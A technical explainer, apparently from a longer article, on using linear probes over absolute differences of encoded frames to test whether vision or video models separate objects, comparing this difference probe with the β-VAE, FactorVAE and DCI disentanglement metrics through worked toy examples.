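# Testing whether a model separates objects: linear probes on differences between encoded frames, and what linear separability shows

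## Objects, latent codes and linear probes

An early stage of a neural network that works with images or video turns each picture into a list of numbers. Later stages use that list instead of the pixels, for example to predict the next frame. Training, not an engineer, determines what each number represents, so researchers have to examine the numbers to find out what information they hold.

A common way to examine those numbers is to train a second, much simpler classifier on them and see whether it can predict something already known about the picture. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice back to 2015, when researchers first tried it on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses for words. The method also works on models of video, where it bears on the old question of whether a model separates the objects in a scene. "Separates" can mean at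 least four things, and a good probe score is direct evidence for only one of them.

### Five blocks on a grid

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, built a toy world of five coloured blocks on a 5 × 5 grid. At each step an agent can push any block one cell up, down, left or right, but the block doesn't move if another block or the edge of the grid is in the way. Two blocks never share a cell, so the scene has 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 arrangements, about 6.4 million.

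The model receives a colour picture of 50 by 50 pixels, or 7,500 numbers. But a row and a column for each of the five blocks, ten numbers in all, are enough to describe the scene. Researchers call such underlying quantities factors of variation. Colour is not a factor of variation here because the colours never change.

The encoder is the part of the model that turns the picture x into a vector z = e(x), called the latent code. Each number in z is a coordinate, also called a neuron or dimension.

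Some architectures divide the code into parts in advance. In the model of Kipf and colleagues, a convolutional network turns the picture into a fixed number of maps, each of which can act as a mask for one object. A smaller network, shared across the maps, then converts each map into a short vector called a slot. The full code is the set of slots. The design doesn't assign objects to slots, so the model has to learn the assignment from pixels, without labels, and it may fail.

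A code without slots is a distributed code. In *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) describe it as one that represents a scene, and potentially its objects, in overlapping populations of neurons. Most ordinary vision networks use distributed codes. They have no part reserved for the red block, so if they represent it separately from the blue one, they learned to do so during training.

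A code can separate properties without separating objects. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a code with separate features for colour and shape. A red apple and a green pear together activate the features for red, green, apple and pear. A green apple and a red pear would produce the same code, so the code doesn't record which colour belongs to which fruit.

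### Disentanglement, first of properties and then of objects

Neat separation is called disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual informal definition, that a change in a single factor of variation should lead to a change in a single factor of the code. The paper adds that no formal definition is widely accepted.

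Part of the trouble is that the informal definition combines several requirements. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) separate three of them in *Measuring Disentanglement*. Modularity means that each factor affects a subset of the code that no other factor affects. Compactness means that this subset is small, ideally one coordinate. Explicitness means that the factor's value can be recovered from the code. Compactness is the doubtful requirement. If a code stores an angle as one number, that number jumps from 2π back to 0 as the object completes a turn. Storing the angle's sine and cosine avoids the jump but takes a second coordinate. That seems worthwhile, and people mostly care about modularity anyway.

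*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal definition based on modularity. It starts by sorting the possible changes to the world into independent kinds. A code is disentangled with respect to that sorting if it splits into subspaces, each affected by only one kind of change. In the paper's example, a single object moves on a grid and changes hue. One disentangled code for it consists of three complex numbers, for horizontal position, vertical position and hue. A step to the right multiplies the first number by a fixed amount and leaves the other two unchanged.

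Whether a code counts as disentangled depends on how the changes are sorted. Higgins and colleagues describe a code with one subspace for hue and another for position, in which horizontal and vertical position are mixed. They point out that this code is disentangled if the sorting has two kinds of change (hue and position) but entangled if it has three (hue, horizontal position and vertical position). So researchers have to choose what to separate first, and they need not choose single properties.

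The natural way to sort changes to the blocks is by object, so that everything that can happen to the red block is one kind of change and everything that can happen to the blue block is another. (This fits the mathematics only loosely, since Higgins and colleagues assume that a further change can always undo the first, which isn't true of a push against a wall.) Saanum and colleagues use disentanglement in this sense. A change to one object should alter only one subspace of the code, and changes to other objects should leave that subspace alone. This definition doesn't restrict how the red block's row and column relate to each other within its subspace.

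### Why a rotated code can still be compositional

Disentanglement is easy to confuse with compositionality, which is a different property. A code is compositional, roughly, if it represents scenes as combinations of reusable pieces. In *COAT*, Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022) describe this geometrically: adding the same object at the same place to two different scenes should shift both codes by the same vector.

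Suppose the red and blue blocks slide along separate rows, with red in column r and blue in column b. The code (r, b) is then fully disentangled. Rotating it by 30 degrees mixes the two positions, so the first coordinate becomes 0.87r − 0.5b and the second becomes 0.5r + 0.87b.

| One step to the right by | Change in the original code | Change in the rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| the red block | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) |
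| the blue block | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.87) |

After the rotation, every move changes both coordinates, so neither coordinate belongs to a single block. But a step of the red block still adds the same pair of numbers wherever the blue block is. The rotation also loses no information, since rotating back recovers the original. Xie and colleagues therefore call such a code compositional but no longer disentangled.

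Higgins and colleagues would probably be more lenient, because their definition lets a subspace have any basis. The rotated code still has a "red direction" and a "blue direction", even if neither lies along a coordinate. The definitions differ on what counts as a part of the code. Xie and colleagues require distinct dimensions, and Saanum and colleagues, in their strict definition, require populations of neurons that do not overlap. This stricter reading, in which a part is a set of coordinates, is the relevant one for any test that examines the code coordinate by coordinate.

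### Linear probes and linear separability

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image classifiers. The researcher freezes the model, collects its codes for many labeled pictures, and fits a classifier to them. For each code z, the classifier computes one score per label, s = Wz + b, and picks the label with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the code's coordinates plus a constant, and only the weights W and constants b are trained. Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer because it takes a reading without affecting the model.

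The probe measures linear separability. Two classes are linearly separable if some weights w and constant b make w·z + b positive for every code z in one class and zero or negative for every code in the other. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the two classes. With more than two classes, there are more boundaries, all flat.

Linear separability is a much narrower property than the presence of the information in the code. Suppose the code is again (r, b), with two columns, 0 and 1, and the label is whether the two blocks stand in the same column. The answer is "yes" at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and "no" at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear probe would need w·z + b to be positive at both "yes" points and zero or negative at both "no" points. But the two "yes" scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two "no" scores, so the same total would have to be both positive and not positive. No linear probe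 can therefore separate the two answers, even though the code contains all the information needed to tell them apart.

One reason to use a linear probe, despite its limits, is that the form of information matters as well as its content. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds more information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to run from the lion. Deeper layers of a network can't gain information about the input, but they can put it in a form that is easier to use. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% on raw pixels to 31% near the output.

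The other reason to use a linear probe is that a more powerful one might solve the task itself. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, use only linear readouts because a flexible enough one could succeed by memorising on any encoder that gives different inputs different codes. Belinkov reports the opposite view, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a code holds, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) still finds no consensus. The two views partly address different questions, though, and a linear probe is a sensible choice for testing how easily later computation could access the information.

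A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the code lacks the information, because the code may represent it in different terms from the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an example from a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black stone" and "white stone", but 99% when they were "my stone" and "your stone".

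All five blocks are in every frame, so there is no single object for a probe to identify from one frame's code. Saanum and colleagues instead change one block between two frames and train the linear classifier on the absolute difference of the two codes, |Δ|, with the changed block as the label. We can call this a difference probe.

### Four claims about objects in a code

Someone who reports a high score on such a test might want to conclude any of the following.

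1. Object identity is readable: a linear classifier can tell from the code which object changed.
2. The objects are separate: each has a part of the code to itself.
3. The code composes: what works for familiar arrangements of objects also works for new ones.
4. The model uses the information: its own output depends on it.

The probe measures readability, which is useful because a model can fail to encode an object. Kipf and colleagues note that models trained to reproduce pixels can ignore something small but important, such as a bullet in an Atari game, and a probe is an easy way to catch this. But readability is a weak property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that even a random network, given enough features, lets a linear probe recover the underlying factors.

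Separateness is a stronger property than linear separability. If every block has its own coordinates, and every move registers in them, then the entries of |Δ| within each block's coordinates add up to more than zero for the moved block only. A difference probe can compute these sums, so it will get a perfect score. But a perfect score does not show that the blocks have separate coordinates. Saanum and colleagues imagine one object that always changes the first coordinate a little and the second a lot, and another object that does the opposite. A linear classifier tells them apart without error, yet both objects use both coordinates. This is good enough for finding out which block moved, but resetting a few coordinates to erase the red block from the code, or to overwrite its position, would change the blue block too.

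Composition matters because no model is trained on every combination. Kipf and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, which covers at most 2% of the possible arrangements of the blocks. Under Uselis and colleagues' definition of compositional generalisation, a readout trained on some combinations has to be right on all of them, and training it on a different suitable sample should not change its answers. An inspector who plans to rely on a probe after deployment needs something like this, since the arrangement that causes trouble may well be one that nobody tested. Separate parts in the code would help, and Xie and colleagues argue that exact disentanglement guarantees compositional structure, but the rotated code shows that disentanglement isn't required.

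Whether a model uses the information in a code depends on what happens after the encoder. Lee and colleagues distinguish the step from input to code, where information may take a linear form, from the step from code to output, where the model may or may not use it. A probe tests only the first step. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so a probe's success shows a correlation between code and label but does not show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. A model could also rely on information in a form that no linear probe can read.

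Explaining a model's mistakes, or steering it by editing its latent code, requires evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) takes the standard position that this evidence has to come from intervention. With the blocks, that would mean altering the part of the code that a probe associates with the red block, letting the model predict the next frame, and checking whether the red block appears somewhere else.

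## Running the test: from pairs of frames to a score

Saanum and colleagues call complete disentanglement "a tall order" for a model without slots, so their test gives a percentage instead of a yes or no. The difference probe has six steps.

1. Train the model, then freeze its encoder e.
2. Make pairs of frames (x_t, x_t+1) in which exactly one object changes and everything else stays the same.
3. Label each pair with the object that changed.
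4. Encode both frames and take the absolute difference in every coordinate: |Δ| = |e(x_t) − e(x_t+1)|.
5. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from |Δ|, with an L1 penalty, which is a charge on the total absolute size of the weights.
6. Report the classifier's accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting.

Most of these steps involve a choice that can raise or lower the score.

### Which changes go into the pairs

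Ordinary video rarely contains suitable pairs of frames because several objects tend to move at once. Saanum and colleagues therefore made separate evaluation videos for each of their five datasets, in which one object changes while the others stay still. The scenes should still resemble the training data, as these do, because an encoder may handle unfamiliar images badly for reasons unrelated to objects.

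For the five blocks, a pair consists of the frames before and after a push to one block. Pushing a block into a wall or another block changes nothing, so |Δ| is zero everywhere and the pair has no correct label. Anyone who labels pairs by the action instead of the outcome will accidentally leave these pairs in the data.

One of Saanum and colleagues' datasets has four coloured shapes that move, turn, grow and shrink. If the heart only turned and the square only moved in the evaluation pairs, a classifier could score well by telling turns from moves, even if the code contained no information about which shape had changed. This is a danger with a distributed code, in which shrinking the heart may have much the same effect as shrinking the square. The remedy is to give every object the same kinds of change, in the same sizes and proportions. *LinSlot* (2026), which studies slot-based models,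 matches changes strictly, using sets of four images made up of two pairs. Each pair differs in one attribute of one object, and the attribute and its values are the same in both pairs.

The labels also need to keep the same meaning across the dataset. "The red block" is clear because the blocks never change colour. But Saanum and colleagues also used MOVi-A, a set of simulated 3D videos in which the number of objects and their shapes vary between videos. There the tester has to decide when objects in different videos belong to the same class, and the score depends on that decision.

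### Why the signs go

Subtracting one frame's code from the other's removes much of what the frames share, such as the background and the positions of unchanged objects. The difference still has a direction, which is a problem for a linear classifier.

If moving the red object one step right changes the code by v, moving it back changes the code by −v, and both pairs of frames are labeled "red". A linear classifier's score at the midpoint of two vectors is the average of its scores at those vectors. The midpoint of v and −v is the zero vector, so a classifier that scores red above blue for both moves must also score red above blue at zero. But the blue object's moves also come in opposite pairs, and classifying them correctly requires scoring blue above red at zero. So no linear classifier can get every signed difference right if each move appears with its reverse. Taking absolute values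 turns v and −v into the same vector, which removes the conflict.

Taking absolute values loses some information. If the rotated code described earlier were turned by 45 degrees instead of 30, moving either block one step would give |Δ| = (0.71, 0.71), and the probe could not distinguish which block had moved.

### Keeping slots in order

Step 4 compares each coordinate of one encoded frame with the same coordinate of the next, which makes sense only if that coordinate has the same role in both. This is automatically true of a distributed code, but may not be true of a slotted code, because its slots can swap objects between frames.

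The model of Kipf and colleagues keeps its slots in the same order, because its first map always becomes the first slot. Slot Attention, another slotted model that Saanum and colleagues trained, may reorder them. Its slots compete for parts of the picture, usually from a random start, so the slot that captures the red block in one frame may capture the blue block in the next. Suppose each slot holds one number, the block's column, with red in column 2 and blue in column 4. The code is (2, 4). If red then moves to column 3 and the slots swap, the new code is (4, 3). The probe receives |Δ| = (2, 1), as if both blocks had moved, when the correct vector is (1, 0).

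Matching the slots before subtracting fixes this. In the example, the total change is 3 if the slots stay in their given order and 1 if they are swapped back, so the tester would swap them back. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) uses a related rule for image pairs in which one object has shifted by a known amount. It compares every slot of the first image, plus the shift, with every slot of the second, and picks the pair with the smallest squared distance. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) instead links each representation to a true object by comparing masks, the outlines of the regions that objects occupy. It uses Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

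Both approaches bias the test. Matching by similarity needs only the codes, but it favours whichever pairing makes the change look small, and it can treat a large move as a swap. Matching by masks uses the objects' true positions, an advantage that a distributed code doesn't get.

Some models reduce the problem during training. Slot-based video models enforce consistency over time so that a slot keeps its object (Wei, Nejjar and Fink, 2026, *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations for Video Dynamics Modeling*). It's still worth checking that slots keep their objects, because a probe on slots joined end to end relies on their order. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020), for example, joins slots this way before fitting linear regressors. A report that compares slotted and distributed models should at least state its rule for matching slots.

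### The penalty and the held-out pairs

The classifier is an ordinary linear probe with |Δ| in place of the code, so its scores are s = W|Δ| + b. Fitting it means choosing W and b to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An L1 penalty sets weights that barely improve the fit to exactly zero, whereas the common alternative, an L2 penalty, penalises squared weights and tends to leave many small ones. The L1 penalty favours a classifier that relies on few coordinates, which suits a test inspired by disentanglement. It also makes the weights easier to interpret, but they can still mislead. If five coordinates carry the same information about the red block, the classifier may use one and ignore the other four, making the red block look more localised than it is.

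The penalty also makes the result depend on the scale of each coordinate. A coordinate that varies over a small range needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this disadvantage. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) normalises codes this way for its own metric. The tester can choose λ on a third set of pairs, separate from the training and test pairs.

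Accuracy on the training pairs is nearly worthless when the code is long. Saanum and colleagues' distributed models have 50 coordinates on the simpler datasets and 500 on the 3D ones. With 500 coordinates, a linear classifier without a penalty can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 501 pairs, unless the pairs happen to line up in some special way. This is why the score should come from held-out pairs. Pairs that start from the same frame should all go on the same side of the split, or near-copies of the training pairs will end up in the test set.

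The probe's accuracy also has to be compared with random guessing. With M equally common labels, random guesses are right 1/M of the time, which is 20% for five objects. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest using this chance level to rescale the score, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. An accuracy of 70% on five objects then becomes (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.63.

### A small case with three objects

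Suppose a scene has a red, a blue and a green block, and the encoder turns each frame into four numbers. All the numbers here are invented. In the first pair, the red block moves, and the code changes from (1.2, −0.4, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.4, −0.1, 0.5, 1.3). Subtracting the second code from the first gives Δ = (0.8, −0.3, 0.0, −0.4), and taking absolute values gives |Δ| = (0.8, 0.3, 0.0, 0.4). Five more pairs complete the training set.

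| Training pair | Object that changed | Absolute difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | (0.8, 0.3, 0.0, 0.4) |
| 2 | red | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5) |
| 3 | blue | (0.3, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5) |
| 4 | blue | (0.2, 0.9, 0.0, 0.4) |
| 5 | green | (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4) |
| 6 | green | (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5) |

The fourth coordinate changes by about the same amount whichever block moves, so it doesn't help identify which one moved. Suppose the fitted weights are (3, 0, 0, 0) for red, (0, 3, 0, 0) for blue and (0, 0, 3, 0) for green, with all constants zero. These weights classify all six training pairs correctly.

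Other weights would give the same predictions. With (2, −1, −1, 0) for red, (−1, 2, −1, 0) for blue and (−1, −1, 2, 0) for green, the gaps between the three scores are unchanged. But the absolute weights add up to 12 instead of 9, so the L1 penalty favours the earlier, simpler set.

Six held-out pairs give the score.

| Held-out pair | Object that changed | Absolute difference vector | Scores for red, blue, green | Prediction |
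|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | red | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5) | 2.1, 0.6, 0.3 | red |
| 8 | red | (0.4, 0.5, 0.0, 0.4) | 1.2, 1.5, 0.0 | blue |
| 9 | blue | (0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.9, 2.4, 0.3 | blue |
| 10 | blue | (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.6, 1.8, 0.3 | blue |
| 11 | green | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.3, 0.6, 2.1 | green |
| 12 | green | (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.9, 0.3, 1.5 | green |

Five of the six predictions are right, so the accuracy is 83%, against 33% for guessing. The error is on pair 8, where the red block's move happened to change the second coordinate more than the first. Every red move in the tables changes the second coordinate as well as the first, but the weights don't show this overlap, because red's weights are zero everywhere except on the first coordinate.

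### The ancestor: the β-VAE metric

Saanum and colleagues describe their test as a variation on a metric from *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), which came out a year before Higgins's formal definition of disentanglement. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes a picture as a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and learns to rebuild the picture from values drawn at random from those distributions. The β-VAE puts a heavier weight, β, on the part of the training objective that encourages independent coordinates. Higgins and colleagues needed the metric to show that this separated the factors of variation better.

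Their main test data were 737,280 small pictures, each showing one heart, oval or square. Each shape appears in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. The metric concerns all of these factors except shape.

1. Pick one factor at random, for example size.
2. Draw two full sets of factor values that agree on size and are otherwise independent, and render a picture from each.
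3. Encode both pictures, using the means, and take the absolute difference of the two codes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for L pairs, with the same factor fixed, and average the L difference vectors into one.
5. Build many such averages and train a linear classifier to predict which factor was the fixed one.
6. Report its accuracy on fresh averages.

If size has its own coordinate, the difference in that coordinate is zero for every pair that agrees on size, and the classifier only has to identify which coordinate is zero. Higgins and colleagues use differences so that the classifier's inputs vary less and depend less on the particular pictures. Their linear classifier can't do nonlinear disentangling, but it can still do linear unmixing, as *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) points out.

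Saanum and colleagues credit their L1 penalty to this paper, but Higgins and colleagues describe an ordinary softmax classifier with no penalty, trained with the Adagrad optimiser until it converges. This leaves some details open, and later users have settled them differently. Locatello and colleagues average 64 pairs, train on 10,000 averages, test on 5,000, and use the default logistic regression in the scikit-learn software library. Kim and Mnih average 200 pairs and train for 10,000 iterations. They found that the score kept rising with more iterations, but each evaluation already took half an hour on a graphics processor. The metric is still used, for example in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026).

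The score also depends on how researchers combine repeated runs. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude failed runs. Saanum and colleagues averaged over all their training runs, five on the simpler datasets and three on the 3D ones, which better reflects a typical run.

### Holding one fixed, or changing one

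The older metric holds one factor fixed and varies the rest, while the newer test changes one object and holds the rest fixed. With two objects, these would be the same design with the labels swapped, but with three or more they differ.

In the three-block example, suppose that one block stays still in each pair while the other two move, that their effects on the code add, and that these effects are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs in any coordinate. Two changes of size a and b then produce an absolute change of either a + b or |a − b|, and the average of these is the larger of a and b. Applying this to each block's average change from the training pairs gives the following averaged vectors:

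| Object held fixed | Average absolute difference vector |
|---|---|
| red | (0.25, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45) |
| blue | (0.85, 0.25, 0.70, 0.45) |
| green | (0.85, 0.80, 0.05, 0.45) |

A low value in the first coordinate now indicates red, whereas a high value did for the difference probe, so the weights of 3 have to become −3. The other objects also affect the evidence more. With five blocks, four would move in every pair, and a coordinate that responds slightly to all of them would be unlikely to fall near zero when the fifth stood still. In the newer design, the other objects contribute nothing of their own to |Δ|, because they don't move.

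In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) name the two properties behind these designs. For an encoder and blocks, consistency means that red's part of the code stays the same when red is still and the other blocks move. Restrictiveness means that when only red moves, nothing outside red's part changes. Neither implies the other. Suppose the code is (r, r + b), where r and b are the columns of the red and blue blocks, and the first coordinate is assigned to red and the second to blue. Red's part is consistent, since it doesn't depend on b, but not restricted, since moving red also changes the second coordinate. Blue's part is restricted but not consistent.

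The choice of design therefore matters for a single object but not for all of them together. Shu and colleagues prove that consistency for every factor is equivalent to restrictiveness for every factor, and that either amounts to full disentanglement. But both tests report a classifier's accuracy, which can be perfect without full disentanglement. The code (r, r + b) is another example, because a one-cell move gives |Δ| = (1, 1) for red and (0, 1) for blue, which a difference probe separates without error.

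Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced an earlier change-one metric in *Relevance Factor VAE*. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe it, the metric fixes every factor except one and finds the coordinate that varies most. It computes that variance over a batch of samples, whereas Saanum and colleagues classify each pair separately.

### Averages and single pairs

The β-VAE metric could hardly work without averaging. When a pair is chosen to share the same horizontal position, there is a one in six chance that its randomly drawn sizes also match, and then you couldn't tell from the difference which match was deliberate. Over 64 pairs, such coincidences have little effect on the average.

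Averaging over L independent pairs also makes weak signals easier to detect, because it divides the standard deviation by √L. Suppose a coordinate of |Δ| averages 1.0 under one label and 1.2 under the other, with a standard deviation of 0.8 under both. If the noise is roughly normal and the labels are equally common, a cut at 1.1 gives these results:

| Pairs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Accuracy |
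|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 64 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 256 | 0.05 | 98% |

Every row uses the same code and differs only in the tester's choice of L. *β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in practice. Raising L from 16 to 256 increased scores markedly, especially for two classical linear methods used as baselines, and made the β-VAEs harder to tell apart. The type of classifier mattered much less. On the shapes data, average scores ranged only from 78% to 81% across two linear classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest.

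In the three-block example, averaging would hide the one mistake. The two held-out red pairs average to (0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.45), which the same weights correctly classify as red. They also classify the blue and green averages correctly, so accuracy rises from 83% to 100%.

With enough averaging, the β-VAE metric shows whether factors have different average effects on the code, even if the difference is small. A difference probe on single pairs tests whether one change is enough to identify the object. This is harder, and closer to the situation of someone watching a model frame by frame. The single-pair score depends on everything that varies between pairs, including how far the object moved and, in a distributed code, where the other objects were.

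The two tests also differ in the size of the changes. The older metric redraws the varying factors from their whole range, so a shape may jump across the picture, whereas a block in the newer test may move by a single cell. Because of all these differences, a code that scores 80% on one test isn't necessarily as good as a code that scores 80% on the other. A tester can average pairs in a difference probe too, but the score means little unless L is reported with it.

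## Reading the score: what it overstates and what it misses

A difference probe can score 100% on a code that mixes its objects together, and it can do no better than guessing on a code that separates them. Four small made-up codes illustrate this. In each, the encoder adds no noise and the blocks slide smoothly along separate rails, so a single number gives each block's position.

### Five blocks in two coordinates

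Saanum and colleagues warn about the case where two objects both change both coordinates, but in different proportions. More objects make the problem worse, as when five blocks share a code of only two coordinates and each block moves the code in its own direction.

| Block | Change in the code for a move of one unit to the right |
|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) |
| orange | (0.96, 0.28) |
| yellow | (0.8, 0.6) |
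| green | (0.6, 0.8) |
| blue | (0, 1) |

The code is the sum of these five vectors, each multiplied by its block's position. The vectors have no negative entries, so moving a block by m units in either direction gives |Δ| = |m| times that block's vector. If the probe uses the same five vectors as its weights, with all constants zero, each block's score is |m| times the cosine of the angle between its vector and the moved block's vector, because every vector has length 1. That cosine is 1 for the block that moved and less than 1 for the others, so the probe picks the right block whatever the size of the move.

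Yet nobody could recover the five positions from this code. If yellow and green each slide one unit left while red and blue each slide 1.4 units right, the code doesn't change, because (0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 1.4). A linear regression from the code to the positions would reveal the problem through its R², the share of a position's variance that it explains. If the positions are independent, R² averages exactly 2/5 over the five blocks, the number of code coordinates divided by the number of blocks.

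So a perfect score may show only that moving different blocks shifts the code in different directions. Researchers call it superposition when a code packs in more features than it has dimensions. Noise limits how many features fit. Red's and orange's scores differ by only 4% when either block moves, so a little noise would cause mistakes. But a code with 50 coordinates has room for far more directions than a code with two.

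### A block that the code ignores

Suppose the scene has a red, a blue and a green block, but the code contains only the red and blue positions, (r, b). When green moves, |Δ| = (0, 0), and a probe can learn that no change in the code means green moved. For example, it can score red by the first entry of |Δ|, blue by the second, and green by a constant c.

The probe then classifies green's moves correctly for any c above zero, and red's and blue's moves correctly if they change the code by more than c. It can therefore be perfect if the encoded blocks have some minimum move size m and c is between 0 and m. The grid world meets this condition because every successful push moves a block by exactly one cell, but slow objects in a video might not. If red's and blue's moves were spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit, with c = 0.05, the probe would mistake 5% of them for green and its accuracy would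 be 97%. Larger weights on red and blue would lower the threshold, but the L1 penalty discourages large weights.

Kim and Mnih raised this objection against the β-VAE metric. The pattern is reversed there, and the classifier recognises the missing factor because the coordinates for all the other factors vary. In their example, a β-VAE trained on the 2D shapes stored horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored rotation, and still scored 100%.

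Only one object can be missing from the code without lowering the score. If the code ignored two of five blocks, their moves would look identical, and the probe could get only one of the two right, for a score of 80%. With three blocks missing the score would be 60%, and with four missing it would still be 40%, twice the rate for guessing. Listing the average |Δ| for each block would show which ones the code ignores.

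### Separate directions and a chance score

The probe can also understate how well a code separates objects. In the two-block code rotated by 45 degrees, mentioned earlier, each block has its own direction, but |Δ| is the same for both, so the probe gets 50%.

The information is in the signs.

| Move | Change in the code | Product of the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| red to the right | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 |
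| red to the left | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.5 |
| blue to the right | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.5 |
| blue to the left | (0.71, −0.71) | −0.5 |

These four points form a square, with each block's two moves at opposite corners. If the four moves are equally common, a linear rule can get at most three of them right, or 75%. One such rule answers "red" only when the two coordinates add up to more than 0.71. Ordinary logistic regression won't find even this rule, because opposite moves with the same label cancel out and the best fit has all weights at zero.

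The product of the coordinates is positive for red and negative for blue, so it separates the blocks completely. A tester could add such products to the probe's inputs. The tester could also keep the probe linear and give it signed differences with four labels instead of two (red right, red left, blue right and blue left), then merge the answers by block. This works here because each move has its own direction.

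The probe fails completely only if the two blocks' changes are exactly equal in size in every coordinate. At 30 degrees, |Δ| is (0.87, 0.5) for red and (0.5, 0.87) for blue, and the probe is perfect again. In a code with 50 coordinates, all 50 changes would have to match in size, which is unlikely. Near-ties combined with noise are more likely, and they would lower the score, but not to chance.

### One block that always moves further

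Now suppose the code is a single number, r + b, and that in the evaluation pairs red always moves three units and blue always one. Then |Δ| is 3 for red and 1 for blue, and a threshold of 2 gives 100% accuracy. But the code has no information about which block moved, so if red moved one unit, the probe would output "blue".

The trick works for any number of blocks, as long as each has its own step size. If five blocks move 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, a linear probe can identify all five from one coordinate by giving block k the score k|Δ| − k²/2. For |Δ| = 3, the five scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5, so the probe picks block 3.

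Moving the blocks by matched distances removes this shortcut here, and accuracy on two blocks falls to 50%. Matched distances may not be enough with real pictures, because a large object changes more pixels than a small one when both move the same distance, and that difference may carry over into the code.

### The majority vote

Kim and Mnih designed a replacement for the β-VAE metric. Their metric is usually called the FactorVAE score, after the model in the same paper.

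1. Measure each coordinate's standard deviation over the whole dataset, and drop the coordinates that carry no information about the picture.
2. Pick a factor, and draw a batch of pictures that agree on that factor and vary in all the others.
3. Encode the batch, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and compute its variance within the batch.
4. Find the coordinate with the lowest variance, and count this as one vote linking that coordinate to the chosen factor.
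5. Repeat many times, then assign each coordinate to the factor with which it has the most votes.
6. Report how often these assignments give the right factor, preferably on fresh batches.

Kim and Mnih used batches of 100 pictures and 800 votes. The whole calculation took a few seconds because there is no classifier to optimise. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still reports this score, alongside the disentanglement score described below. To apply Kim and Mnih's score to objects, a tester would hold one block still in each batch and move the others.

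The vote handles three of the four codes well. Each coordinate can stand for only one block, so two coordinates can score at most 40% on five blocks, and the single coordinate r + b can score at most 50% on two. Step sizes don't matter, because each batch draws the moving blocks' positions from their whole range. When green is missing from the code, both coordinates vary as usual even while green is held still. The vote then goes to red's or blue's coordinate, which is always wrong, so the score is 67%.

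But the lowest variance doesn't have to be close to zero. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, keeping the red block fixed leaves 25% of the first coordinate's variance and 75% of the second's, so with reasonably large batches the vote goes to the first coordinate. Keeping the blue block fixed does the opposite. The score is 100%, even though both blocks use both coordinates. At 45 degrees the variances tie and the score falls to 50%. The majority vote is therefore no better than the difference probe at detecting a partial rotation.

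### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores instead of one, now known together as DCI. A probe, either a linear regression with an L1 penalty or a random forest, predicts each factor's value from the code. The fitted probe gives an importance R_ij for each coordinate i and factor j. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines the three scores for K factors and L coordinates, with the importances for each factor scaled to add up to 1.

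- Disentanglement (D) is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor. For coordinate i, divide its importances by their total to get shares P_ij, and compute D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij. This is 1 if one factor has the whole share and 0 if all factors have equal shares. D is the average of D_i, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.
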